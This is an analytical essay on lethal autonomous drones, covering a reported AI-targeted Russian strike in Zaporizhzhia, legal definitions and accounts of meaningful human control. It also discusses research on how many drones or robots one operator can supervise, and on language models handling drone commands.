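The best-documented recent case of a drone reportedly choosing its own target is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, with help from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

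The drone was a Molniya, a small fixed-wing aircraft that looks like a model plane. It arrived with about five others, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station, 14 kilometres from the front line. On the way it compared its camera images with stored images of the terrain, so it needed no pilot to stay on course.

Near the station, the software looked for an object of a type it had learned to recognise. The investigators think it picked the propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building close to the station and never reached the tanks. It hit the wall of an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering there, so accounts that it struck the gas station are not quite right.

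Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May and has aimed them at gas stations and military recruitment centres. Kramer could not establish why Russia picked those targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

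Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as defence minister, described tests in Russian-held Crimea. By late August there were no reports of deaths from the tests, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

### Why analysts disagree about how autonomous it was

Meduza and Bondar call the drone fully autonomous, while McAuliffe calls the same strike an example of "partial autonomy". They seem to agree on what happened, since in each account people sent the drone towards the gas station and software made the final choice. They differ over which of these decisions counts as choosing a target.

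In Kramer's account, people chose a particular gas station and the software chose to hit a propane tank there. Whether the software chose the target depends on which of the two counts as the target. If it was the station, the software only picked the point to hit, as it might steer for the engine of a battle tank that a person had marked. Hindustan Times gives people a smaller role, reporting that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating any target.

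The Geneva text doesn't clearly settle whether the drone was a LAWS. Russia could claim that it was not, because its operators had determined a specific target, the gas station. The reply would be that they gave the drone a category, propane tanks, and let it find one. A good way to decide would be to know whether the drone would have attacked a propane tank in somebody's yard if it had passed one on its final approach. If so, it was choosing from a category. If its software allowed it to attack only inside the grounds of the station, Russia's argument would be stronger. The published findings do not include this detail.

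On present evidence, the drone probably chose the target itself, because training software to recognise propane tanks in general makes most sense if nobody is going to mark a particular one. But calling the whole attack "fully autonomous" is misleading, because people made the decision that put civilians in danger. Unless the Ukrainian army was using the gas station, it was a civilian object that should not have been attacked, even by a drone that recognised propane tanks perfectly.

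The drone killed three people because it failed to steer around a building, not because it chose them as targets. Col. Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that "machines are making decisions to strike", and that seems true of the tanks. A pilot with a working camera link might have seen the wall, or the people beside it, and turned away. Nobody could intervene here, though the same is true of a Shahed that flies to fixed coordinates. The strike is therefore stronger evidence of the danger of sending drones into a city with no way to recall them than of software mistaking civilians for targets.

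### The V2U and the limits of wreckage

Another Russian drone, the V2U, had attracted such claims before the Molniya did. McAuliffe writes that it was fully autonomous and that Russia fielded it in early 2025. Ukrainian specialists who took apart recovered V2Us found an Nvidia computer running software that could recognise objects, track them and pick where to strike. By late 2025 some V2Us had no equipment for communicating with an operator, and McAuliffe concludes that nobody controlled them after launch.

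Other Ukrainian analysts describe the same technology more modestly. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* quotes one who compares the V2U's machine vision to a self-guiding warhead and says it is used for "terminal targeting". If so, the drone might only be homing in on a target that a person had chosen. The descriptions could also apply to different versions of the drone, or to different missions. McAuliffe does not describe a particular strike in which the V2U picked the target, so the claim that it can do so rests on what investigators found inside the aircraft.

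If investigators recover an intact drone with no antenna, it almost certainly had no radio link, but they would also need to rule out a fibre-optic cable, which some pilots in Ukraine use to avoid jamming. Without either kind of link, nobody could have approved the final attack or called it off. But someone could still have chosen the target before launch, as people do for most cruise missiles, which don't need a link to an operator either.

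The onboard computer is weaker evidence that a drone chose its own target, because a drone that locks on to a tank its pilot has marked can carry the same airframe, camera and computer as one that searches for tanks by itself. Bondar called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the module, a Jetson Orin, has many uses. It costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia sells it to students and start-ups. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia has also put Jetson modules into a Shahed variant and a cruise missile.

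A drone that can choose its own target differs from one that can't in its software. Ukrainian officials say that the Russians had left the module in the Zaporizhzhia drone unencrypted, so specialists could examine its terrain images and the code showing what kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. This is the strongest evidence that the drone could choose a target. If the module had burned or been encrypted, the only evidence would have been the missing antenna and a computer that anybody can buy.

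Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the debris of two other drones that had not exploded. The reporters photographed the modules, which Nvidia confirmed were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The account of that drone's software therefore depends on Ukrainian officials and specialists, who are well placed to know but belong to one side of the war.

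A wreck cannot show what the operators knew. Investigators may be able to work out the route from the stored images and, if a log survives, might learn whether somebody entered a particular target. But they would need orders, intercepted conversations or witnesses to find out whether an officer had checked the gas station for civilians, or had considered what the software would do if it found no propane tanks.

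### The objection that "capable of" covers too much

Many drones could either wait for a pilot to confirm each target or attack without confirmation, depending on one setting. If a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is defined by what it can do, an army with such drones still seems to own a LAWS even if it always requires confirmation. India had proposed replacing "can" with "designed to" in the definition. Czechia worried that the definition would cover air defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming missiles. It wanted to consider what people and machines each do in a particular operation, as well as the technology.

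The first reply is that purpose would be a worse test. A government can declare any purpose for a drone, and investigators cannot determine the real one from the wreckage. In Zaporizhzhia, the investigators could at least read the code to see what the drone was able to attack.

The second half of (a) also removes much of the problem. If a pilot marks a tank and the drone attacks that tank, the exception applies even though the drone could have searched for one itself. The same drone may therefore count as a LAWS in one attack and not in the next. This will not satisfy anyone who wants a fixed list of forbidden models, but it fits the way armies would use such drones.

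Classifying a weapon as a LAWS does not automatically make it illegal. The December draft contained bans on some uses, but for other weapons it mostly called for limits on use and for tests, training and legal reviews, which a careful army would want for a drone with an autonomous mode anyway. France said in Geneva that a weapon outside the characterisation still has to comply with the law of war.

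These replies answer most of the objection but leave two difficulties. The exception depends on whether a pilot marked the tank, and not only on the drone's capabilities, so it brings back some of the uncertainty the capability test was supposed to avoid. A state accused of letting a drone choose its target could insist that a person had designated it, and investigators might not be able to disprove this from the wreckage.

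The meaning of "capable" is also unclear for software. An autonomous mode that is installed but switched off is surely a capability, since the crew could turn it on before the next flight. A mode that the manufacturer could add in a later update is more doubtful. If it counted, nearly every drone with a camera and a decent computer would be capable of choosing its own targets, and the word would no longer distinguish one drone from another. The sensible reading is that "capable" covers what the drone could do with the software it carried at launch. An army could then keep its drones outside the characterisation by leaving the target-hunting software off them, and an investigator who recovered a drone with a readable computer could check that the software was absent.

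## What meaningful human control requires, and why

Many governments and campaigners want a rule requiring meaningful human control over attacks. This roughly means that people must understand and influence each use of force well enough to answer for it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British organisation that works on policy and law to prevent harm from weapons.

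Roff and Moyes's briefing for the 2016 Geneva talks, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, starts from two observations. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a button whenever a computer recommends it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Neither observation explains why control matters or how much of it is enough.

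### The reasons for demanding control

The legal argument begins with the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. These duties require judgements that only people can make, such as whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. A person must therefore make these judgements for every attack, and needs enough control over the attack to do so.

Article 36 argues that only people can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because nobody can say exactly where the balance tips and whoever weighs them makes a moral decision. The anthropologist Suchman, in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, adds that military rules always need interpretation, unlike the rules in software. In 2011, however, Britain's Ministry of Defence thought it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that attacks them by itself, and considered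 this legal if somebody could show that the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 found this view naive because it treats proportionality as a problem that a good enough computer could solve.

The best objection is that the software need not judge proportionality, because a commander can do so before launch. Suppose an enemy battery stands in a desert and nobody lives within ten kilometres. The commander can judge in advance that any strike on the battery will be lawful, and drones that attack only artillery then carry out that judgement. This seems right, but only while the facts stay as the commander knew them. The legal argument therefore supports human control over the circumstances of an attack, but not necessarily human approval of each strike.

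In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility. He held that an army can fight justly only if someone can fairly take the blame for the deaths it causes. With a truly autonomous weapon, the blame could fall on the programmers, the commander or the machine. The programmers cannot foresee everything the weapon will do, and may have warned its buyers about that. The commander did not choose the target. The machine cannot take the blame, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

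Critics reply that commanders are responsible for the weapons they release. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, calls the person who decided to use the weapon a better candidate for blame than the tool, but concedes that it may seem unfair to blame that person for something unpredictable. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that there is no gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to a weapon's use. But that chain shows only that people contributed to a death, not that any of them is to blame, since each may have acted reasonably.

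Suppose tests show that a drone mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a howitzer. An officer who sends dozens of these drones over a crowded city deserves blame when one hits a civilian lorry, because the mistake was predictable. If the officer sends them over farmland that had looked empty for days, and one hits a lorry that nobody had reason to expect, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the same would be true of an ordinary shell. Sparrow's argument is most convincing for weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, and an officer who knowingly releases one of those has already done something wrong. Roff and Moyes point out that the law makes commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they had "effective control" over those subordinates. If users understand and control their weapons in a similar way, it is fair to hold them responsible.

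A third argument is that killing someone respects their dignity only if a person recognises them as a human being and has a reason to kill them. Software that compares sensor data with a target profile does neither, so killing people with it violates their dignity even if the attack is lawful. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who derives the demand for human control from rights to dignity in the Geneva Conventions and other documents.

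One objection to the dignity argument is that other weapons are no more respectful. When a gunner fires at a trench 20 kilometres away, nobody considers the individual soldiers in it, and nobody considers the individual who steps on a landmine. The gunner has at least decided to kill whoever is in that trench, but so has a commander who sends drones to a particular trench. This objection probably defeats the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely disrespectful, but it is less effective against the narrower claim that software should not pick out human bodies as targets. A drone that searches for howitzers may kill their crews, but it doesn't search for people. In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and the dignity argument supports that ban better than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

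The last argument appeals to public conscience. Additional Protocol I contains a version of the Martens clause, which dates from 1899. In cases that treaties do not cover, the clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Proponents argue that if the public rejects killing by machines without human control, the law should reject it too.

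For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 internet users in early 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. They also rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, including a defence system that automatically detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

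| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | The autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, which supports the argument. But its average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Many respondents may have thought that destroying "units" in defence was different from deciding about life and death, or that people had exercised control by setting up the system. Others may hold conflicting views. The averages also leave out people who gave the system no rating, including about a third of the French respondents.

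Moral opposition to lethal autonomy predicted lower support for this system, but a belief that AI benefits society predicted higher support about four times as strongly. Attitudes to autonomous weapons may therefore shift with people's general opinion of AI. Jungherr and colleagues expect moral opposition to matter more if a question describes an offensive weapon. Their sample also excludes Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people might answer differently. The survey is good evidence that people want human control over lethal force, but much weaker evidence that every attack in which nobody approves the individual strikes is against public conscience. The Martens clause may not be enough to make a weapon illegal anyway.

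### Six accounts of control and one attack

Suppose enemy howitzers are shelling a town. A reconnaissance drone finds eight of them, spread over a square of farmland five kilometres on each side, and sees no civilians. The commander sends 40 attack drones into the square for 30 minutes, with orders to hit any howitzer they find. Nobody will approve the individual strikes, and jamming cuts the radio link soon after launch. Twelve minutes later, a column of ambulances enters the square on a road that passes two of the guns.

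A drone might mistake an ambulance for a self-propelled howitzer. Even if it never makes that mistake, it might hit a real howitzer as ambulances are passing.

Article 36 argues that meaningful human control has three requirements. The people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why any specific object is a proposed target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several objects, but control is no longer meaningful if the weapon carries out multiple attacks that each require timely consideration.

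The commander launched the drones deliberately and can be held to account. If the howitzers had stood together and the drones had struck within a minute, this might have been a single attack, and the commander would probably have had control. But the howitzers are far apart, and the drones may hit the last one 25 minutes after the first. Once the ambulances arrived, someone needed to reassess the strikes near the road, but nobody could. By Article 36's account, the commander did not have meaningful control over those strikes.

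**Roff and Moyes.** Moyes is the managing partner of Article 36, and their account builds on the organisation's. It has four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context
- timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

Roff and Moyes also rule out weapons that move from one attack to another without a human order. They want legal judgement at the tactical level, where officers run individual attacks, so a general's approval of the whole campaign is not enough.

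The commander falls short here too, partly because nobody could intervene after launch. Roff and Moyes would allow another system or process to intervene instead of a person, so software that broke off an attack near ambulances would help. But the drones would still have gone from gun to gun without a new order. The commander could insist that the whole half hour was one attack, and Roff and Moyes admit that the law doesn't define in practical terms where one attack ends. They want the requirement for human control to stop armies from stretching the definition of "attack".

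Horowitz and Scharre set a less demanding standard, with three components. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Designers, testers and trainers must have done what is necessary for effective control. Horowitz and Scharre consider a fighter pilot to have meaningful control when firing at an aircraft too distant to see, even though the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide. In an article for Just Security, they argue that a definition must have missed what is new about autonomy if it excludes many weapons that have been used without controversy for decades.

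On this account, the arrival of the ambulances does not show that the commander lacked control. If the commander understood the drones and had good reason to expect the road to be empty for half an hour, the launch was probably an informed decision. The case would be different if the pictures were several hours old or a field hospital stood just outside the square.

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. Liu and Xu write in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that the two philosophers drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own.

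The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that someone involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The approaching ambulances are a strong reason to wait. Drones that respond only to the shape of a howitzer would attack anyway, so they fail the tracking condition however careful the commander was. Drones that recognise ambulances and hold their fire could meet the condition without anyone intervening. It is hard to test whether drones meet it, though, because a drone may avoid every vehicle with a red cross and still attack a gun beside an unmarked van full of wounded people, when the reason to wait is just as strong.

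In 2019 the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued that armed forces spread control across the targeting process, so it is a mistake to look for it only in the last person to touch the weapon. Different people gather intelligence, select targets, estimate damage, give legal advice and choose weapons. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, but the attack can still be under human control.

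Judging the drone attack would require knowing whether the intelligence staff had studied the road, whether anyone had asked the medical services about their plans, and who had decided that 30 minutes was safe. If they had all done their jobs well, this account could favour the commander. The account describes real armies better than one that imagines a single person at a screen. But when many people share control, each may assume that somebody else has checked the road, and earlier staff work will not stop a strike once the ambulances turn up unannounced.

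Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. They credit the term to Devitt, who in 2023 proposed instructions for autonomous systems modelled on the directives patients write in advance about their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and leaves the method to subordinates. They object that control assumes micromanagement and may need a radio link that the enemy can jam. That may be a fair objection to Roff and Moyes's account, but Horowitz and Scharre's requires neither micromanagement nor a radio link.

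The commander would satisfy this account by ordering the drones to stop the shelling but never to strike within, say, 200 metres of a medical vehicle, as long as training and tests had shown that the drones could follow such an order. It is less clear what happens when a limit gets in the way of the mission.

Hepworth and colleagues imagine a robot vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report if a change of route will add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, and the vehicle's report doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this afterwards. That is sensible for an ambulance, but an attack drone that treated its limits the same way might strike 150 metres from the column because the purpose was to stop the shelling. For attacks, at least some limits must hold even if that makes the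 mission fail.

The accounts diverge further if the facts change. If the drones can recognise ambulances and hold their fire, they could satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and probably Hepworth and colleagues, but not Article 36 or Roff and Moyes, because no person considered the later attacks. If instead the link works and an officer watching the road can recall the drones within seconds, Roff and Moyes would have the timely intervention they want, but they would also want a human order for each new attack.

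Horowitz and Scharre's account is the easiest for armies to accept. A commander can meet all its requirements and the drones may still hit an ambulance. This is not necessarily a flaw, because careful gunners also kill people they could not have known were there. But the account does more to protect commanders from unfair blame than to protect civilians who enter the target area.

### Limits on target, area, time and number

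If nobody can approve each strike, a commander can still limit what the drones may attack, where, for how long and how many times. The commander makes one assessment in advance and restricts the drones to situations it covers, whereas approval requires a person to check each target shortly before the strike. These limits can replace approval if every strike within them would be lawful on facts that the commander knows and that are unlikely to change before the time limit expires.

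Some older weapons already depend on such limits. Article 36 discusses sensor-fuzed weapons, such as artillery shells whose submunitions scan for vehicles as they fall. The argument that they are legal is that the user understands the sensor and controls where and how long it operates. The submunitions search a small patch of ground for seconds. Forty drones searching 25 square kilometres for half an hour would apply the same idea over a much larger area and a much longer time. Roff and Moyes warn that both changes are likely to make outcomes harder to predict.

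The longer an attack lasts, the more likely it is that a medical vehicle will enter the square before it ends. If medical vehicles enter at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that at least one enters during an attack lasting *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/2), or about 4% for five minutes, 22% for thirty minutes and 63% for two hours. Six five-minute waves would also total half an hour, but the commander could check the road before each wave and cancel it if ambulances were coming.

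A smaller area is also easier to check. A square with sides of one kilometre has a fifth of the boundary that vehicles could cross, and a twenty-fifth of the space in which someone might already be hiding, compared with a square with sides of five kilometres. The commander would need several such squares to cover eight scattered guns, but could check them one at a time.

How well a limit on target type works depends on what else is in the area. If the software mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a howitzer, the expected number of false targets is 0.02 in an area with 20 lorries and five in a city with 5,000.

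The ICRC also wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as howitzers. A bridge or a civilian lorry becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, which a drone can't tell from its shape. The rule would also exclude propane tanks at a civilian gas station, like those the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently searching for.

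Limiting the number of strikes contains the damage when the software is wrong. All 40 drones run the same software, so if one mistakes an ambulance for a howitzer, others may well do the same. One reason Horowitz and Scharre give for demanding control is that a single failure could lead an autonomous weapon to attack many wrong targets. The commander knows of eight guns, so a limit of 12 strikes would allow for a few misses without leaving dozens of drones to search for anything else that looks like a gun.

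Limits fail when something important changes without breaching them. The strike stays within the commander's limits despite the ambulances, because the drones are in the right square, time is not up and the howitzers are real. A gun also still matches the target profile when its crew tries to surrender. Limits also fail if a drone cannot tell that it has crossed them, as when jammed satellite navigation leads it out of the square. An enemy who learns the target profile can build decoys that match it and place them where a strike will do the most harm.

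Commanders can also weaken their own time limits by repeatedly extending them. If they extend a 30-minute attack nine times without looking at the area again, they have authorised a five-hour attack based on one old assessment. Requiring a person to approve each strike would solve some of these problems, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could weaken that safeguard too.

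### Whether the phrase is too vague for law

In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook supports requiring meaningful human control but calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful" unless someone refines what it means in practice, and proposes a three-factor test. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that the phrase could become an "empty platitude" that only appears to resolve the problem. Commanders have good reason to worry about this, because the same launch can satisfy one account of control and violate another. It would be unfair to convict an officer for following one account instead of another.

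People disagree about what humans should control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that others had dropped Article 36's reference to individual attacks. Without that reference, "meaningful human control" could mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or attacks. Other official wording is hardly more exact. The United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Geneva drafts use "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

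Roff and Moyes reply that "meaningful" mainly signals that states still have to work out what kind of control is necessary. Defenders of the phrase can also point out that the law of war is full of vague standards, such as the requirements that attackers take "all feasible precautions" and avoid "excessive" harm to civilians. Article 36 notes that lawyers and states disagree about which factors count in proportionality and how to deal with uncertainty, yet armies apply the rule all the time.

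This comparison is fair but limited, because "feasible" has a history of interpretation that "meaningful human control" lacks. Many military manuals explain "feasible" as whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, and officers can also draw on legal advisers and decades of practice. Meaningful human control could acquire a similar history if states adopted it, but armies might buy many drones before that happens.

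The vagueness of "meaningful human control" matters more for some uses of the phrase than for others. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish between control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing law, and control as an additional legal requirement. Engineers can work with a fairly loose principle, but states would need to know much more precisely what an additional requirement covers, because a weapon that failed to meet it would be illegal even if an army could follow every other rule while using it.

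But Roff and Moyes have the better argument here, because simply telling armies to obey existing law would not remove the vagueness. An army could describe a week-long hunt across a whole province as one attack, have a general approve it once, and claim that someone had made the necessary judgement.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend that states spend less effort defining autonomous weapons and more specifying what human control must include. A treaty could state the general standard and attach specific duties to it. One might be that drones must stop searching once the commander no longer has good reason to trust the latest information about the area. Under that rule, the commander in the example would have had to find out how long the road usually stays empty before settling on 30 minutes.

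## How many drones one person can direct, and what that does to lethality

Most forms of human control take up an operator's time. An officer checking a road before the next wave of drones can't direct other drones at the same time, so how many drones one person can direct depends partly on how much checking a force wants. Engineers were studying this limit long before January 2026, when the Pentagon official Michael Dodd claimed that a better interface between people and drones would directly affect lethality. Their experiments, together with reports from the war in Ukraine, allow a rough test of his claim.

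Lethality here could mean hits per drone or hits per pilot. A pilot might fly ten drones a day, one after another, and score three hits. If better guidance makes six of the ten hit, hits per drone double. If better software instead lets the pilot send thirty drones and nine hit, hits per drone stay the same but hits per pilot triple. An army short of drones will want more hits per drone, while one short of pilots will want more hits per pilot. Neither measure accounts for whether the targets belonged to the enemy.

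### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can direct at once without loss of performance. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a formula that other researchers had proposed for ground robots:

fan-out = (time a machine can work alone ÷ time needed to instruct it) + 1

Suppose a drone can work alone for 60 seconds before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and an operator needs 10 seconds to correct it. During those 60 seconds the operator can attend to six other drones, so fan-out is 60/10 + 1 = 7.

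This is a theoretical limit, because an operator with seven such drones would be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By these figures, an operator would pass 70% with the fifth drone.

Drones also have to wait when the operator is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed that they need attention. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the instruction time. If each drone waits 20 seconds, fan-out falls to 60/(10 + 20) + 1 = 3.

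The same figures can show which improvements would help most. If spoken orders cut instruction time to zero, fan-out would rise only from three to four. Drones that could work alone for twice as long would raise it to five. A display that removed all the waiting would bring it back to seven. The figures are invented, but they show why faster orders may do little for an operator who loses time mostly by failing to notice things.

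Cummings and Mitchell found that operators did lose most time that way. They asked 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew planned routes, and the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person used one of four displays. The simplest was a table of times, the second showed the table as a visual timeline, and the third also recommended changes to the schedule. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

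Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting, the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one person can direct) in the busier sessions fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. It fell by 36% even when the computer did the firing. The operators who received recommendations spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were not effectively controlling even the four drones they had.

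This partly supports Dodd, since the display affected how many drones a person could manage. But a display that offered more help could also make things worse. With only three people per display, the percentages are too unreliable to apply to other systems.

Fan-out also depends on what performance a force considers acceptable. A drone that only has to stay in the air and keep searching may be able to work alone for an hour, but if a person must look at every target before a strike, it can work alone only until it finds one. Adding a 15-second look to the 10 seconds of instruction and 20 seconds of waiting would reduce fan-out from three to two. A force can therefore raise its fan-out by having operators check less, even if nothing else improves.

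### One person and a hundred robots

The formula works best for drones that operate separately and need separate instructions. In a swarm, one order can direct twenty drones. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) criticises older fan-out models for assuming that a person deals with one machine at a time. Perkins also finds the models' predictions too optimistic, because their variables mix what the robot can do with how the person behaves.

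The largest published test of one person directing a real swarm comes from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" The researchers studied two commanders at a November 2021 exercise at Fort Campbell, an army base with a mock town for urban combat training.

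The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with the robots in it. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in phases, and the commander started the phases one by one. The commander could also give new orders, such as to survey a building, and software normally chose which drones or ground robots to send.

During 12 shifts, sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software combined these into a workload estimate, and Adams and colleagues counted 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, reached that level.

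Some periods were worse than the average. When senior visitors came to watch, the commander had to keep as many robots moving as possible, and 16% of the estimates in those 35 minutes showed overload. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, on a day when the communications network kept failing. Hardly any robots were moving at the time, but the commander was struggling to get orders through to simulated vehicles.

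One commander felt "red lined" when the team could not trust the software to pick the vehicles and someone had to select them by hand. At other times the team kept giving orders while the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, which the commander described as "flying blind."

The evidence is weaker than the "Yes!" suggests. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for hours every week. Other people changed the batteries, watched for accidents and sometimes told the commander what to do next. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, although watching the swarm was a large part of the job.

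On the day of the visit, the commander had 91 physical vehicles and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, some several times. The total passed 100 only after the team added 30 virtual vehicles.

More importantly for an attack, the commanders did not have to recognise targets. Enemies, civilians and bombs were represented by printed tags that the robots' cameras could read easily, and software looked up what each tag meant. In earlier exercises the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the connection was limited. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software that had to identify real objects might make more mistakes and so give the commander more work. The study shows that a well-trained person can send 100 robots to places and keep track of the mission, but not that the same person could verify what each robot was about to hit.

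A swarm's size would also change in combat, as the enemy shoots drones down and the operator launches more. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour.

Viewers' accuracy changed little when the number of drones differed by two between clips. When the number rose by eight or more, they did worse than when it stayed the same, and when it fell by as much, they did slightly better. This suggests that adding drones may briefly make an operator less aware of what the swarm is doing. But the viewers were members of the public recruited online, and they only watched. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such monitoring, while a real operator would spend more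 time assigning tasks and solving new problems. They also consider it impractical to set one maximum swarm size, because the limit varies so much with the task and the interface.

### Orders in plain language

The Pentagon wants its orchestrator to accept spoken orders. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant experiment so far, tested software that transcribes speech and then uses a small language model to identify the action and the drone or team that should carry it out. The software could choose among 13 actions and nine addressees, such as "drone two" or "team red".

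The software got both the action and the addressee right in 70.5% of commands with clean sound and 62.9% with background noise. It misidentified the addressee far more often than the action, in about a quarter of the clean commands compared with about one in twelve. One cause was that the speech recogniser wrote "too" for "two" or "read" for "red". Without rules for words that sound alike, the software got both parts right in only about half of the clean commands.

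These rates don't measure how often real drones would do the wrong thing, because the researchers used synthetic voices, with 11 regional accents, and made the test harder by leaving the addressee out of some commands. Their design also requires the software to ask for clarification when it is unsure. But sending an order to the wrong drone is a serious error in an attack, because if "drone two, stop" goes to drone three, drone two carries on towards its target.

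The design also requires the operator to confirm critical commands, including an order to abort the mission, even when the software assigns high confidence to its interpretation. This prevents a misheard word from ending a survey, but it would suit an armed drone less well. An attack drone that waits for confirmation before aborting may stop too late, whereas an unnecessary stop usually means only a missed target.

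To run a mission, a language model must coordinate the drones as well as understand the order. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could do this in simulation, from take-off to the end of the mission, without human help. The models received written orders, such as to spread out over an area or fly in formation. They struggled to do even simple tasks reliably unless the researchers gave them planning tools and added software that stepped in when a mission was incomplete or a command invalid. The models included GPT-5.2, which newer ones had overtaken by December 2026, so current systems may do better.

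Real drones are harder still to steer. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) tested how well models could steer a single small drone from its camera images. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 45% of real flights and 64% of simulated ones, and Claude Opus 5 in 30% and 46%. Each model made only 20 real flights. A much smaller model trained for the task succeeded in 55%, which suggests that a general-purpose language model is not the obvious choice for steering. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), which also used one drone, the best combination of models completed only 40% of its missions even in simulation.

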